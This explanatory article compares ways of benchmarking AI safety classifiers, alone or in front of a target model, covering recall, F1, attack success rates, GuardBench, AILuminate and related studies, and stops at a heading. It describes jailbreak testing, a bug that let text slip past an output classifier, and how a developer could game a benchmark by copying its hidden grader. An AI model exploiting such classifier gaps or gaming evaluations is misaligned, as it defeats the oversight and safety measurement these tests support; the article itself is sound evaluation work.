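# Testing AI safety classifiers alone or as part of a deployed system: how benchmark scope affects comparison

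## What guard models are and what a test of one can include

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt, a response or an action as safe or unsafe. Companies that build products on large language models run a guard alongside the target model, which carries out the user's request, and block or divert whatever the guard flags. Meta, Google, NVIDIA, IBM and Alibaba have released guards that anyone can download, while OpenAI and Amazon offer moderation as a hosted service.

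Benchmarks of these guards differ in how much of the product they run. Some give the guard a fixed list of labelled texts and count its mistakes. Others run the guard and the target model together and examine the final output. A benchmark's scope is the set of components it runs and the outcome it scores.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Before the question reaches the target model, an input guard reads it and returns a label. If the label is "safe", the target model writes an answer. An output guard then reads the answer, often along with the question, and returns its own label. If that label is also "safe", the user sees the answer.

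*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses this path. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested. The input guard stops bad requests early, which saves the cost of running the target model on them. The output guard is meant to catch harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. Some products screen only the input or only the output.

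Many guards are themselves language models. The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, which has 12 billion parameters, describes a classifier that writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, lists which of 14 categories it violates. The categories include violent crimes and false information about elections. An output guard can also check an answer before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at Anthropic that sees the user's prompt and checks the answer in batches of tokens while the target model is still producing it, so it can flag an answer mid-sentence.

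What the user notices depends on the rule the product applies after a flag. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys and benchmarks defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. It assumes the simplest rule, in which the product discards the response and shows a stock apology.

Other rules are less drastic. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to a second one that uses more compute. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier, which the team had set to flag about 0.1% of ordinary conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. A test of the first classifier alone would show many false alarms, very few of which would affect users.

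A flag can also send the request to a different model. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's recent models, the product passes it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning are blocked rather than passed to another model, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who call the models from their own software receive a response marked as a refusal, sometimes after part of an answer has already arrived. They can turn on an automatic retry with another model, so the same flag can lead to a refusal or a useful answer.

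Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Artificial Analysis uses "guardrail model" for the classifier that makes the decision and "guardrails" for the wider set of rules and filters around it. Wang and colleagues call every external defence a guardrail, and they compare Llama Guard with a filter that blocks statistically improbable text and a method that alters the prompt several times and takes a vote over the answers. The last two are not guard models in the sense used above, but a "guardrail benchmark" may rank all three in one table.

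### Five scopes, from weights to application

The narrowest benchmark loads the guard's weights, feeds in raw text and scores the label. For a small classifier of the older type, this tests the whole guard. MetaHateBERT, for example, has 110 million parameters and assigns a text one of two labels without instructions. A guard that generates its verdict as text needs an instruction specifying what to judge, so testing its weights alone is more of a limiting case than a usable test.

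The next scope adds the prompt template and the policy, which is the written definition of unsafe content. The benchmark still scores a label, but the label now depends on the wording of the template and policy as well as the model's weights. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards from Alibaba. Their template contains a task definition, the policy, a list of categories, the conversation and the required output format. When the guard judges a response, the template also includes an instruction to identify whether the response is a refusal.

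Some guards come with only part of this. Artificial Analysis could run Llama Guard 4 with its built-in template and WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, with its makers' published prompt. But gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma require the user to supply a policy or criterion. The firm wrote one for each, so those three guards' scores depend partly on its wording.

The wording of a judge model's instruction can greatly change its results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) includes a test of a general-purpose Llama model as a judge, using four versions of the instruction on 10,054 prompts that were either harmless or contained instructions planted in outside content. The share of planted instructions that the judge caught ran from 11% under one wording to 93% under another, while its false alarms on harmless prompts went from 1.4% to 18.9%. A guard with specialised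 training and a fixed template should vary less, but the experiment doesn't show how much less.

A benchmark at this scope also has to convert each guard's answer to "safe" or "unsafe", including answers such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial". The classifier can itself be a small system. In *GLiGuard* (2026), fixed rules combine several predictions, including the type of harm and the type of attack, into a verdict.

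To test a vendor's hosted moderation service, the benchmark sends text to the vendor's servers and gets back a verdict. It scores labels as before, but the result now also depends on everything the vendor runs around the classifier, including settings, thresholds, any extra filters, and whichever version is live that day. Published tables often put these services next to downloadable weights. *Poly-Guard* (2025) lists an average F1 (a combined accuracy score, defined below) of 0.283 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail and 0.478 for Llama Guard 2 on test material derived from the EU AI Act. Because the Bedrock score is for a service and the Llama Guard 2 score is for a model, a reader can't tell from the table which part of the service is responsible for the gap.

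A benchmark that includes the target model sends a harmful request through the guard and the target model, applies the rule for what happens after a flag, and checks whether the system produces a harmful answer. In Wang and colleagues' formal definition, an attack succeeds only if the guard allows the exchange and the target model still produces something harmful. The benchmark also needs a way to judge which answers are harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack.

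The widest scope is the full application, including its retrieved documents, tools and conversation history. Harmful instructions may be in a web page that an agent opens, and the harm may be an action, such as sending an email, with no offensive text involved. Developers therefore place safeguards at several points. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card, which discusses safeguards over user inputs, tool interactions and final outputs. Some guards can't process agent inputs. *When Benchmarks Lie* has no score for Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard on its agent inputs because neither accepts the tool descriptions in those inputs. A benchmark of the full application scores what the agent did and whether it completed its task.

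### Scoring labels

Take a guard and a test set of 1,000 prompts, 200 of them unsafe. The numbers are invented.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Safe prompts | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the guard flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of safe inputs that it wrongly flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. (Artificial Analysis instead reports specificity, the share of safe inputs that the guard correctly leaves unflagged, which is 95% here.) Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe, here 150 of 190, or about 79%.

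F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to about 77%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so a guard can't buy a good F1 with high precision and poor recall. The 760 safe prompts that the guard correctly let through appear nowhere in the formula.

With the guard's weights fixed, these numbers still depend on the operating point and prevalence. The operating point is the score threshold at which the guard flags an input. Lowering it catches more unsafe prompts but also flags more safe ones. Prevalence is the share of inputs that are unsafe. When it falls, precision falls too, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

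Operators of live systems often publish the share of all traffic that the guard flags. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic. Where unsafe requests are rare, this share is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate, but it gives no information about recall.

### Scoring runs

The same invented guard can also be tested in front of a target model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that end in a harmful output or action. If the target model declines 35 of the 50 unsafe prompts that the guard misses and answers the other 15 harmfully, that rate is 15 of 200, or 7.5%. If each safe prompt sets a task and the system completes 700 of the 760 that get through, task completion is 700 of 800, or 87.5%. The guard causes 40 of the 100 failures by blocking safe prompts, and the target model causes the other 60 by failing the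 task.

A guard's 75% recall isn't enough to calculate a 7.5% attack success rate, which also depends on how the target model responds to the prompts the guard misses. Wang and colleagues measured both the guard's misses and the resulting harmful answers with real models. They used an early version of Llama Guard to screen prompts for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Averaged over nine sets of attacks, the guard let through 70.4%, but only 22.7% of all attacks led to a harmful answer. Without a guard, the figure was 23.7%, so the target model was doing nearly all of the refusing. Both models are old by now, but the distinction between a guard's miss rate and a system's attack success rate also applies to newer models.

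When the same guard read the answers instead of the prompts, the share that it let through fell to 22.5%. For an output guard, Wang and colleagues count a pass only when the target model writes a harmful answer and the guard misses it. The figure therefore depends on the target model's behaviour as well as the guard's accuracy, so the drop does not show that the guard classifies answers three times as well as prompts.

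Isolated tests and system tests also use different units of analysis. An isolated test scores only the guard's labels on fixed inputs, so it counts one label per input. A system test runs the guard and target model together and counts one outcome per run. A single run may call the guard many times, because the guard may check the request, each document the agent opens, each tool call and the answer. Suppose an agent's task involves 20 such checks and the guard wrongly flags 1% of safe inputs. If the errors are independent and any flag ends the run, about 18% of legitimate runs will fail (1 − 0.99²⁰).

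Evaluation software can hide where such a failure came from. By default, Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats a classifier's refusal as ordinary model output. The run is then scored, typically as zero, and according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, nobody can distinguish that zero from a genuine failure at the task. An evaluator can instead have Inspect report refusals as errors or let another model take over the refused request. In the second case, Inspect records which model served the request, and readers of the results need that record because the model that finished the job may not be the one the evaluator asked for.

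### The usual test sets, and one guard's scores

Four test sets turn up again and again in work on guards.

- WildGuardTest, which came out with the guard described in *WildGuard* (2024), has about 1,725 synthetic and human-written items, with labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.
- ToxicChat holds about 5,100 test prompts that real users typed into a public chatbot demo, roughly 7% of them toxic.
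- XSTest pairs 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words with 200 unsafe ones, to expose guards that react to vocabulary.
- HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful behaviours for testing whether attacks get through to a model.

A test set can serve more than one scope. HarmBench is meant to test how well models resist attack, but papers on guards reuse its prompts as inputs for the classifier alone. Since all of the behaviours are unsafe, precision on them is always 100%, F1 depends only on recall, and a guard that flagged every prompt would score perfectly. WildGuardTest can test a guard on prompts or on responses. Artificial Analysis used only its prompts and left the response field empty, even for guards that have one.

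Llama Guard 4's results vary widely between tests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports results for it and 13 other guards on 79,331 prompts, about 85% of them from a collection of naturally occurring text with automatic toxicity scores. The Qwen Team scored it on public test sets when introducing a competing guard. Meta tested it on model outputs from an in-house set, and NVIDIA reproduces Meta's figures on its page for the model.

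| Source | What Llama Guard 4 labelled | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | Prompts from four datasets | 33.3% | 46.8% |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | ToxicChat prompts | – | 51.3% |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | WildGuardTest responses | – | 66.4% |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | WildGuardTest prompts | – | 73.0% |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | HarmBench prompts | – | 97.2% |
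| Meta, via NVIDIA | Model outputs, in-house English set | 69% | 61% |

Every row scores only the guard's labels, yet F1 ranges from under 47% to over 97%. An attack success rate for a product that includes Llama Guard 4 would be yet another kind of measure. Two reports that give different figures for the same guard may therefore have measured different things.

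## The case for testing the classifier alone

A team that needs a guard has a dozen or more to choose from and can rarely try each one in its own product. With an isolated test, the team can find out which guard labels text most accurately when everything else stays the same. Researchers who build guards commonly test them this way. For example, *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) presents a new guard and scores its labels on eight test sets, including WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest.

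Artificial Analysis argues that guards should be tested separately because a guard's one job is to make fast classification decisions inside a live product. Each product has to balance missed harms against false alarms, delay and cost, and the firm thinks general capability tests and broad safety tests don't show that trade-off clearly enough.

### Holding everything else still

In an isolated test, every guard labels the same texts, so an evaluator can compare two guards prompt by prompt, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose guard A catches 800 of 1,000 unsafe prompts and guard B catches 780. If each guard were tested on its own random sample of 1,000 prompts, the gap of 2 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.8 points and could easily be due to chance. When both guards label the same prompts, only the prompts they disagree on affect the comparison.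 If A alone catches 30 and B alone catches 10, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

A system test loses some of this precision. The target model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In a conversation, if one guard blocks the first message and another lets it through, the guards receive different text from then on.

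The target model can also shrink or widen the gap between two guards. Suppose guard A misses 70% of attacks and guard B misses 35%. If a cautious target model gives a harmful answer to 10% of the attacks that get past either guard, the attack success rates are 7% and 3.5%. If a compliant one does so for 80%, the rates are 56% and 28%. Someone who tested with only the cautious model might call the guards nearly equal, although A misses twice as many attacks as B. Wang and colleagues used a cautious target model in the test described above, so even a perfect guard could have lowered the attack success rate by only 23.7 points. An isolated test has no target model, so any difference in score comes from the guards and their set-up.

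Testing the classifier alone is also cheaper. A guard usually returns a few words, which can be checked against the correct answers in the test set without a paid grader. The open-source tool *guard-eval-harness* runs a guard on more than 80 safety benchmarks with a single command. Comparing 15 guards takes 15 runs of the test set, while comparing them in front of five target models takes 75 runs plus five no-guard baselines, and someone has to grade the answers. The team must repeat part of that work whenever a target model changes. The isolated score stays valid until the guard itself changes, though a hosted guard may change soon.

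Evaluators can also specify an isolated test precisely enough for others to repeat it. Mozilla.ai maintains software that gives developers a common way to call different guards. Its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two guard scores as comparable only if they use the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software.

Teams with opposite needs can use the same test results, recall and false positive rate, to choose a guard, provided their traffic resembles the test prompts. If a product receives 100,000 messages a day, 1,000 of them unsafe, a strict guard with 75% recall and a 5% false positive rate misses 250 unsafe messages a day and blocks 4,950 safe ones. A lenient guard with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate misses 400 and blocks 990. Artificial Analysis suggests leaning towards the lenient kind for consumer chat, social platforms and creative tools,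 and accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses in clinical tools and child-safety services.

When a guard makes a mistake in an isolated test, the evaluator can compare the text, the correct label and the guard's label. If most of the false alarms are XSTest questions about how to "kill" a computer process, the guard is probably reacting to vocabulary. Researchers can also group the mistakes by subject. *GuardSet-X* (2025) reports each guard's F1 by risk category, and its test material covers several domains because the same category can mean different things in different fields.

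### GuardBench and its leaderboard

In 2024, Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published GuardBench, the first large attempt to test many guards alone on the same benchmark. They assembled 40 datasets, five of them new, and tested 13 models. The datasets include prompts in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish.

A public leaderboard followed in 2025. It has six columns, five for prompts (one per language) and one for English exchanges in which the guard must judge the response. Each column reports F1 on at least 30,000 items, and the overall score is the plain average of the six. In November 2025, the leaderboard's results file on Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, had 17 rows, only four more than the number of models in the original paper.

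IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B leads the published ranking of 15 models with an average of 86.4%, followed by three more Granite Guardian models. The best model from another company is NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive, at 82.2%. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced the result when the leaderboard opened and reported that IBM's models held six of the top ten places. Bassani and Sanchez had published their paper before IBM released the models, so the leaderboard was the first public check of the models by outsiders.

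IBM still advertises the six places on its product page, *Granite trust, safety and security*, which also introduces the newer Granite Guardian 4.1. The 15 ranked models don't include that version, Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard, so IBM's lead is over older guard models.

The separate columns are more useful than the ranking. IBM Research reports training Granite Guardian only on English data. The leading model scores 90.1% on English prompts and between 84.8% and 86.4% on prompts in the other four languages, a drop of about four or five points.

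OpenSafetyLab's MD-Judge ranks eleventh overall, with an average of 74.3%, but it scores 85.9% on English responses, second only to the leader's 86.2%. Its average is low mainly because it scores between 66% and 69% on German, French and Italian prompts, and to a lesser degree because of its results on Spanish ones. Four of the six columns contain non-English prompts, so these results weigh heavily on the average. A company that looked only at the overall ranking could pass over one of the best guards on the leaderboard for screening English responses.

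### The Artificial Analysis comparison

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis tested a smaller and newer set of 15 models, giving each the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, after dropping rows without usable labels. Thirteen were safety classifiers. The other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, which Artificial Analysis instructed to act as classifiers and included as an exploratory comparison.

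The firm gave the models only the prompts and set the temperature to 0, except for OpenAI's hosted moderation service, which has no such setting. At temperature 0, a model always chooses its most likely next word, which removes most of the random variation between runs. The firm used one of four prompt configurations for each model, depending on what its maker documents. Each model answered in its own format, and the firm converted each answer to "safe" or "unsafe" and compared it with the dataset's label.

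The headline score is the equally weighted average of three F1 scores, one per dataset. If all the prompts were pooled, ToxicChat would make up 70% of the test. Equal weighting prevents this, but it gives each XSTest prompt about 11 times the influence of a ToxicChat prompt.

The same error rates also produce different F1 scores on the three datasets, because only about 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic while 44% of XSTest prompts are unsafe. A guard with 75% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of about 62% on ToxicChat, where false alarms would make up nearly half of what it flags, and about 83% on XSTest, which has far fewer safe prompts for each unsafe one. The average of the three scores ranks guards fairly on this mixture, but it doesn't estimate accuracy in any product. Artificial Analysis also charts recall and specificity separately and lets readers switch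 between datasets, and those charts are more useful for finding the cause of a low score.

The scores appear in interactive charts. In the accompanying text, the firm argues that no single guard is best, since some catch more unsafe prompts but also block more harmless ones. For a high-stakes product, it advises looking at recall on the harms specific to that field before the average F1.

Artificial Analysis measured latency, the time a guard takes to answer, in a separate run of 450 prompts per model. It drew 150 from each dataset, balanced by label and length. Each model first received 20 warm-up requests that didn't count. The firm then sent the prompts one at a time and timed each until the answer was complete, so the latency includes the time a guard takes to write out any reasoning before its verdict.

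The firm ran all but one of the models on its own servers, with NVIDIA B200-class chips, and measured response times on the same machine. The exception was OpenAI's moderation service, whose response time includes network time to and from OpenAI and isn't directly comparable. Sending one request at a time allows a clean comparison of the other models. However, a busy product sends many requests at once, and a guard that is quick on an idle machine may slow down under that load.

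NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis' partner in the comparison, made four of the 15 models, one of which was only days old. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) dates that model June 2, and Artificial Analysis' *Articles* (2026) dates the comparison June 11. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) says the two companies also worked together that month on a pre-release evaluation of a much larger model.

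Artificial Analysis says it conducted the guard analysis independently, as is its standard practice. It used public datasets and published its prompts in full, so a competitor with suitable hardware could rerun the downloadable models and look for discrepancies. Those disclosures don't show who chose the three datasets or decided to score only prompts, and such choices can favour one guard over another even if nobody alters the results. Still, an outside run is a useful addition to the vendors' own figures. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) acknowledges that NVIDIA itself measured most of the results it publishes for its Nemotron models, and that publishing the test recipes doesn't make those results independent.

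### Combining accuracy and speed in one score

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and latency separately and leaves readers to weigh them. *CircleGuardBench* combines them. Its developer, White Circle, argues that a guard can score perfectly on a benchmark and still fail in production because it is too slow or flags too many harmless requests.

White Circle covered 17 categories of harm, from child exploitation to academic cheating, and added both ordinary safe requests and disguised versions of the harmful ones. It had three language models (Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2) judge the responses in its dataset and discarded those they disagreed on. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the test easier, since the disputed cases are likely to be hard for guards too.

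To calculate its combined figure, the integral score, White Circle first multiplies a guard's F1 scores together, so false alarms lower the result. It then reduces the score separately for errors during the run and for slowness. A guard that labels everything correctly but exceeds the acceptable time limit gets 0.7. The company reasons that slow, perfect work has value but that a live product can't wait for it.

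This sets a fixed trade-off between time and accuracy. Suppose the product contains two F1 scores. The fastest guard, with no time penalty and no run errors, needs only 0.84 on each to score higher than a slow guard with perfect F1 scores, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.71. With four F1 scores, it would need about 0.92 on each. The weight given to speed therefore depends on how many accuracy measures the benchmark's designers chose to multiply, which is unrelated to how long a user will wait.

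A chat service that holds back every answer until the guard finishes might accept a 30% penalty for delay, but a company that screens yesterday's conversations overnight has no reason to. Neither can tell from a single score whether a guard lost points through delay or through missed harms.

Multiplication does have one clear advantage over averaging, because a guard that caught nothing would score zero under White Circle's formula. Wang and colleagues rank guards by a plain average of five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: the attack success rate, the false positive rate, the added delay, the memory used and the share of attacks the guard lets through. A guard that flagged nothing, took no time and used no memory would get full marks on three of the five and score at least 0.6 overall. Prompt-Guard came first in their ranking, even though they warn of possible gaps in its detection.

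White Circle released the leaderboard together with two guards of its own, which it says beat ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics. The company also chose the harm categories and set the size of the time penalty, so readers have good reason to look at the separate accuracy and runtime figures before relying on the combined score.

### Gaps that the testers acknowledge

Artificial Analysis describes its comparison as short of a full benchmark launch. It wants future tests to cover multi-turn conversations, tool calls, images, audio and video. It also wants them to check whether a guard can follow a policy the customer supplies at runtime, and to report throughput and cost as well as latency.

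Artificial Analysis did not test everything that some of the guards in its comparison can do. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety can take an image, a response and a custom policy along with the prompt, but the firm gave it only the prompt. WildGuard judges separately whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful, but the firm scored only the first judgement. Artificial Analysis itself gives the example of a media-generation agent that receives an innocent prompt and produces an inappropriate picture, which a guard that reads only the prompt would miss.

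GuardBench has similar limits. Its response column uses single-turn exchanges, although IBM Research says that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B can flag harmful comments in longer conversations. IBM also says the leaderboard measures how well guards detect hallucinated content (false statements made up by a model), but the six columns score only whether prompts and responses are safe.

Evaluators could fill many of these gaps without running a target model. They could record an agent at work, label each message and tool call, and have every guard classify the same recording. But the recording would continue past any step a guard flagged, showing what the agent did when nothing stopped it. In a live product, the agent would receive a refusal or an error at that point, and it might give up, ask the user for help or try another route.

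## The case for testing the deployed system

A system test scores the result that users of a chat assistant see, which may be an answer, a refusal or an answer that breaks off halfway. That result depends on the target model and the product's rules as well as the guard, whose label users never see.

A test of the classifier alone counts every miss equally, even though the target model will refuse some of the missed requests and answer others with working instructions.

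False alarms vary in cost too. If a guard wrongly flags a joke, the user loses a few seconds. If it wrongly flags the last tool call of a long booking task, the user may lose everything the agent has done so far. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define this cost as

utility impact = E[U(y) − U(y′)],

where y is the target model's answer, y′ is what remains after the guard has acted, U scores how useful an answer is in a given application, and E is the average over many requests. A guard with the higher false positive rate can have the lower utility impact if its false alarms fall on answers that few people needed.

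A product can also mishandle a flag when the classifier works correctly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a guarded version of Claude. One participant seemed to have beaten the system completely, but the team traced the result to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens, about a paragraph, after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have recorded a correct detection and missed the error.

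Some guards can't be tested without running the target model, because they use its internal workings instead of the text, and so their scores depend on which model they are attached to. Wang and colleagues tested one such guard, GradSafe, on the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts with two target models. It let through 59.9% of the prompts when attached to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 99.4% when attached to Vicuna-13B, an older chat model with weaker safety training. Cunningham and colleagues' final system also depends on its target model, because its first stage applies a small formula to the model's internal activations.

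### Holding the target model fixed

The usual protocol is a controlled experiment. The evaluator picks one target model and keeps its version, instructions and settings the same. The evaluator first runs a set of harmful attempts and a set of ordinary tasks without a guard to get a baseline, then repeats both sets with each guard in turn, applying the same rule after every flag. A grader judges the outputs, and the difference from the baseline is the effect of adding that guard.

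Suppose the unguarded model produces harmful output on 24 of 100 attempts and completes 90 of 100 ordinary tasks. Guard A changes these figures to 12 and 88, and guard B changes them to 9 and 74. Guard B prevents three more harmful outputs than guard A, but the system completes 14 fewer tasks, a trade-off that many product developers would reject.

Wang and colleagues applied this protocol to 13 guard set-ups in front of the two target models. They group the five measures in their ranking under security (attack success and guard misses), efficiency (delay and memory) and utility (false positive rate). For delay and memory, they subtract the target model's figure from the guarded system's. They measure the false positive rate on two sets of harmless prompts, 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful but aren't.

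The table gives the attack success rate for some of the set-ups, averaged over nine sets of attacks. GuardReasoner is a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Set-up | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard, reading prompts | 22.7% | 50.6% |
| WildGuard, reading prompts | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard, reading prompts and answers | 15.8% | 22.5% |
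| GuardReasoner, reading prompts | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| GuardReasoner, reading prompts and answers | 14.1% | 19.2% |

When WildGuard read only prompts, it let through 35.2% of attacks whether the target model was Llama 3 or Vicuna. Adding it lowered the attack success rate by 9.4 percentage points for Llama 3 but by 46.4 points for Vicuna. Anyone deciding whether the guard is worth adding needs to know these reductions, which can be measured only by running the target models.

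The no-guard baseline can also reveal a defence that makes attacks more successful. With SmoothLLM, which alters a prompt several times and takes a vote, the attack success rate on Llama 3 was 6.6 points higher than with no guard, even though SmoothLLM let through fewer attacks (49.0%) than Llama Guard reading prompts (70.4%). The whole rise comes from one set of multi-turn attacks, on which the success rate went from 22.7% to 89.3%. A jump that large may partly reflect how the experiment fed those conversations to SmoothLLM, so the result should be checked before anyone rejects the method.

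Even with the target model fixed, the guards didn't all receive the same inputs, because three of the nine attack methods write new prompts in response to the system they face. With one of these methods, Vicuna gave a harmful answer to 53% of 100 attacks when unguarded and 83% behind a filter for improbable text, even though the filter let every attack through. The 30-point difference probably comes from rerunning the attack and getting different prompts. Differences of a few points between guards on these three methods therefore mean little without repeated runs.

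The difference from the baseline also doesn't show the guard share, the proportion of refusals that came from the guard instead of the target model.

### Reading the answer as well as the prompt

A system test can compare the same guard in different positions. On OR-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the harmless prompts when it was given only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when it was given the prompt and the answer together. Llama Guard and GuardReasoner also raised fewer false alarms when given both.

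The likely reason is that the answer adds context. A question about how a poison works may come from a novelist or a murderer, and the prompt alone often doesn't show which. An answer that explains why hospitals stock the antidote gives the classifier much more information to use.

The target model may account for part of the improvement, though. If it declines a harmless question because the wording sounds dangerous, the output guard correctly labels the refusal safe, but the user still gets no answer. Wang and colleagues count only the guard's wrong flags as false positives, so this failure doesn't appear in their utility score, although it would lower a count of completed tasks.

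With both WildGuard and GuardReasoner, the attack success rate was slightly higher when the guard also read the answer, by 0.6 to 1.5 points on Llama 3 and by about 4 points on Vicuna. A guard that reads the answer may therefore raise fewer false alarms simply because it flags less of everything. To tell whether it is more accurate or only more lenient, an evaluator would have to adjust both versions of the guard to the same false positive rate and compare how many attacks each one misses.

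A guard's position also affects delay. Most prompt guards in the comparison added almost no time, and some made the system faster, because the target model doesn't have to answer a blocked prompt. Artificial Analysis timed guards alone, so it couldn't measure the time saved. Output guards in Wang and colleagues' set-up had to wait for the complete answer, unlike Anthropic's classifiers.

### Safety, usefulness and speed

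Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells guards, argue that no guard can improve safety without losing either usefulness or speed. They compared 22 configurations: open models, hosted services such as OpenAI's and Amazon's, and four general-purpose models told to act as moderators. They tested each configuration on five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless or ordinary prompts.

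One reason to test the deployed system is that a model's instructions can change its results. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was told to reason step by step instead of just giving a verdict, its F1 on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, rose from 0.778 to 0.895. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, its F1 fell from 0.963 to 0.821. If every PHTest prompt counts as safe, false alarms rose from about 7% of prompts to about 30%. The average response time on the attack sets rose from 0.4 to 1.9 seconds.

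At the other extreme, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had a perfect F1 on three of the five harmless sets but an F1 of 0.010 on SAGE, one of the attack sets, where it must have flagged almost nothing.

Kuamr and colleagues describe a system test. In their formulas, the target model writes an answer, the guard accepts or suppresses it, and the evaluator records how much usefulness the user loses. But their published tables contain only F1 scores and response times for the guards' decisions, with no attack success rate, task completion measure or baseline without a guard. They also instructed the general-purpose models to judge the user's request, although the guard in their formulas reads the answer. The results are useful as a large isolated test, but they can't show how much harm a guard prevents in a product or how much useful work it blocks.

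They also don't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. None of the 22 configurations scored best in every column, but that is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Enkrypt's hosted guard came fairly close, with an F1 of at least 0.84 on all ten sets and a response time of about 0.05 seconds. The same team created SAGE and assembled two more of the five attack sets, so a customer would want to see that result repeated on someone else's data.

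### Grading the answers

A system test moves the difficult judgement from the guard to the grader, which is usually another model when there are thousands of outputs to read.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, applies this approach at scale. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, in which the "system under test" is a general-purpose chatbot that receives one text prompt and returns one response. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 types of hazard, such as violent crime, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Half of the prompts ask for harmful material directly, and the other half use simple pretexts. The benchmark does not test resistance to skilled attackers.

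The score is the percentage of responses that violate the benchmark's policy. Human annotators are told to judge the response, however bad the prompt is. MLCommons then converts the score to a grade by comparing it with a reference, which is the worse of the scores from the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference score is 2%, a system at 1% or below earns "Very Good" and a system at 6% or above earns "Poor". "Excellent" requires 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference.

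The MLCommons grader combines the verdicts of several models. The candidates included Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's AegisGuard, along with general-purpose models. MLCommons trained candidates on responses labelled by a majority vote of three people. So a benchmark that scores whole systems relies on the same kind of classifier that isolated tests measure, and the accuracy of its grades depends on how well those models classify responses.

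MLCommons keeps secret which models make up its grader and how it combines them. Otherwise a developer could install the grader as an output guard and suppress every answer it would mark as harmful. The system would get a perfect score, even if the grader missed many harmful answers. A milder version of this can happen by accident if the product's guard and the benchmark's grader come from the same model family or were trained on the same data. They are then likely to miss some of the same harmful answers, which makes the system look safer than it is.

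Ghosh and colleagues tuned the grader to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so it often marks safe ones as harmful. They consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and the margin of error around a system's score can span more than one grade. The same grader evaluates the reference models, so part of the error cancels when MLCommons calculates the ratio.

AILuminate has two further limits for anyone choosing a guard. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it tested a mix of hosted services, which may have had extra filters, and downloaded models, which may have run without the filters their makers recommend. Two grades can therefore differ because of the target model, the guard or the absence of a guard, and nobody can tell which without a no-guard baseline. The benchmark also contains no ordinary tasks, so a chatbot that refused every request should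 earn "Excellent" because it would give no harmful answers.

### Anthropic's tests with paid attackers and real traffic

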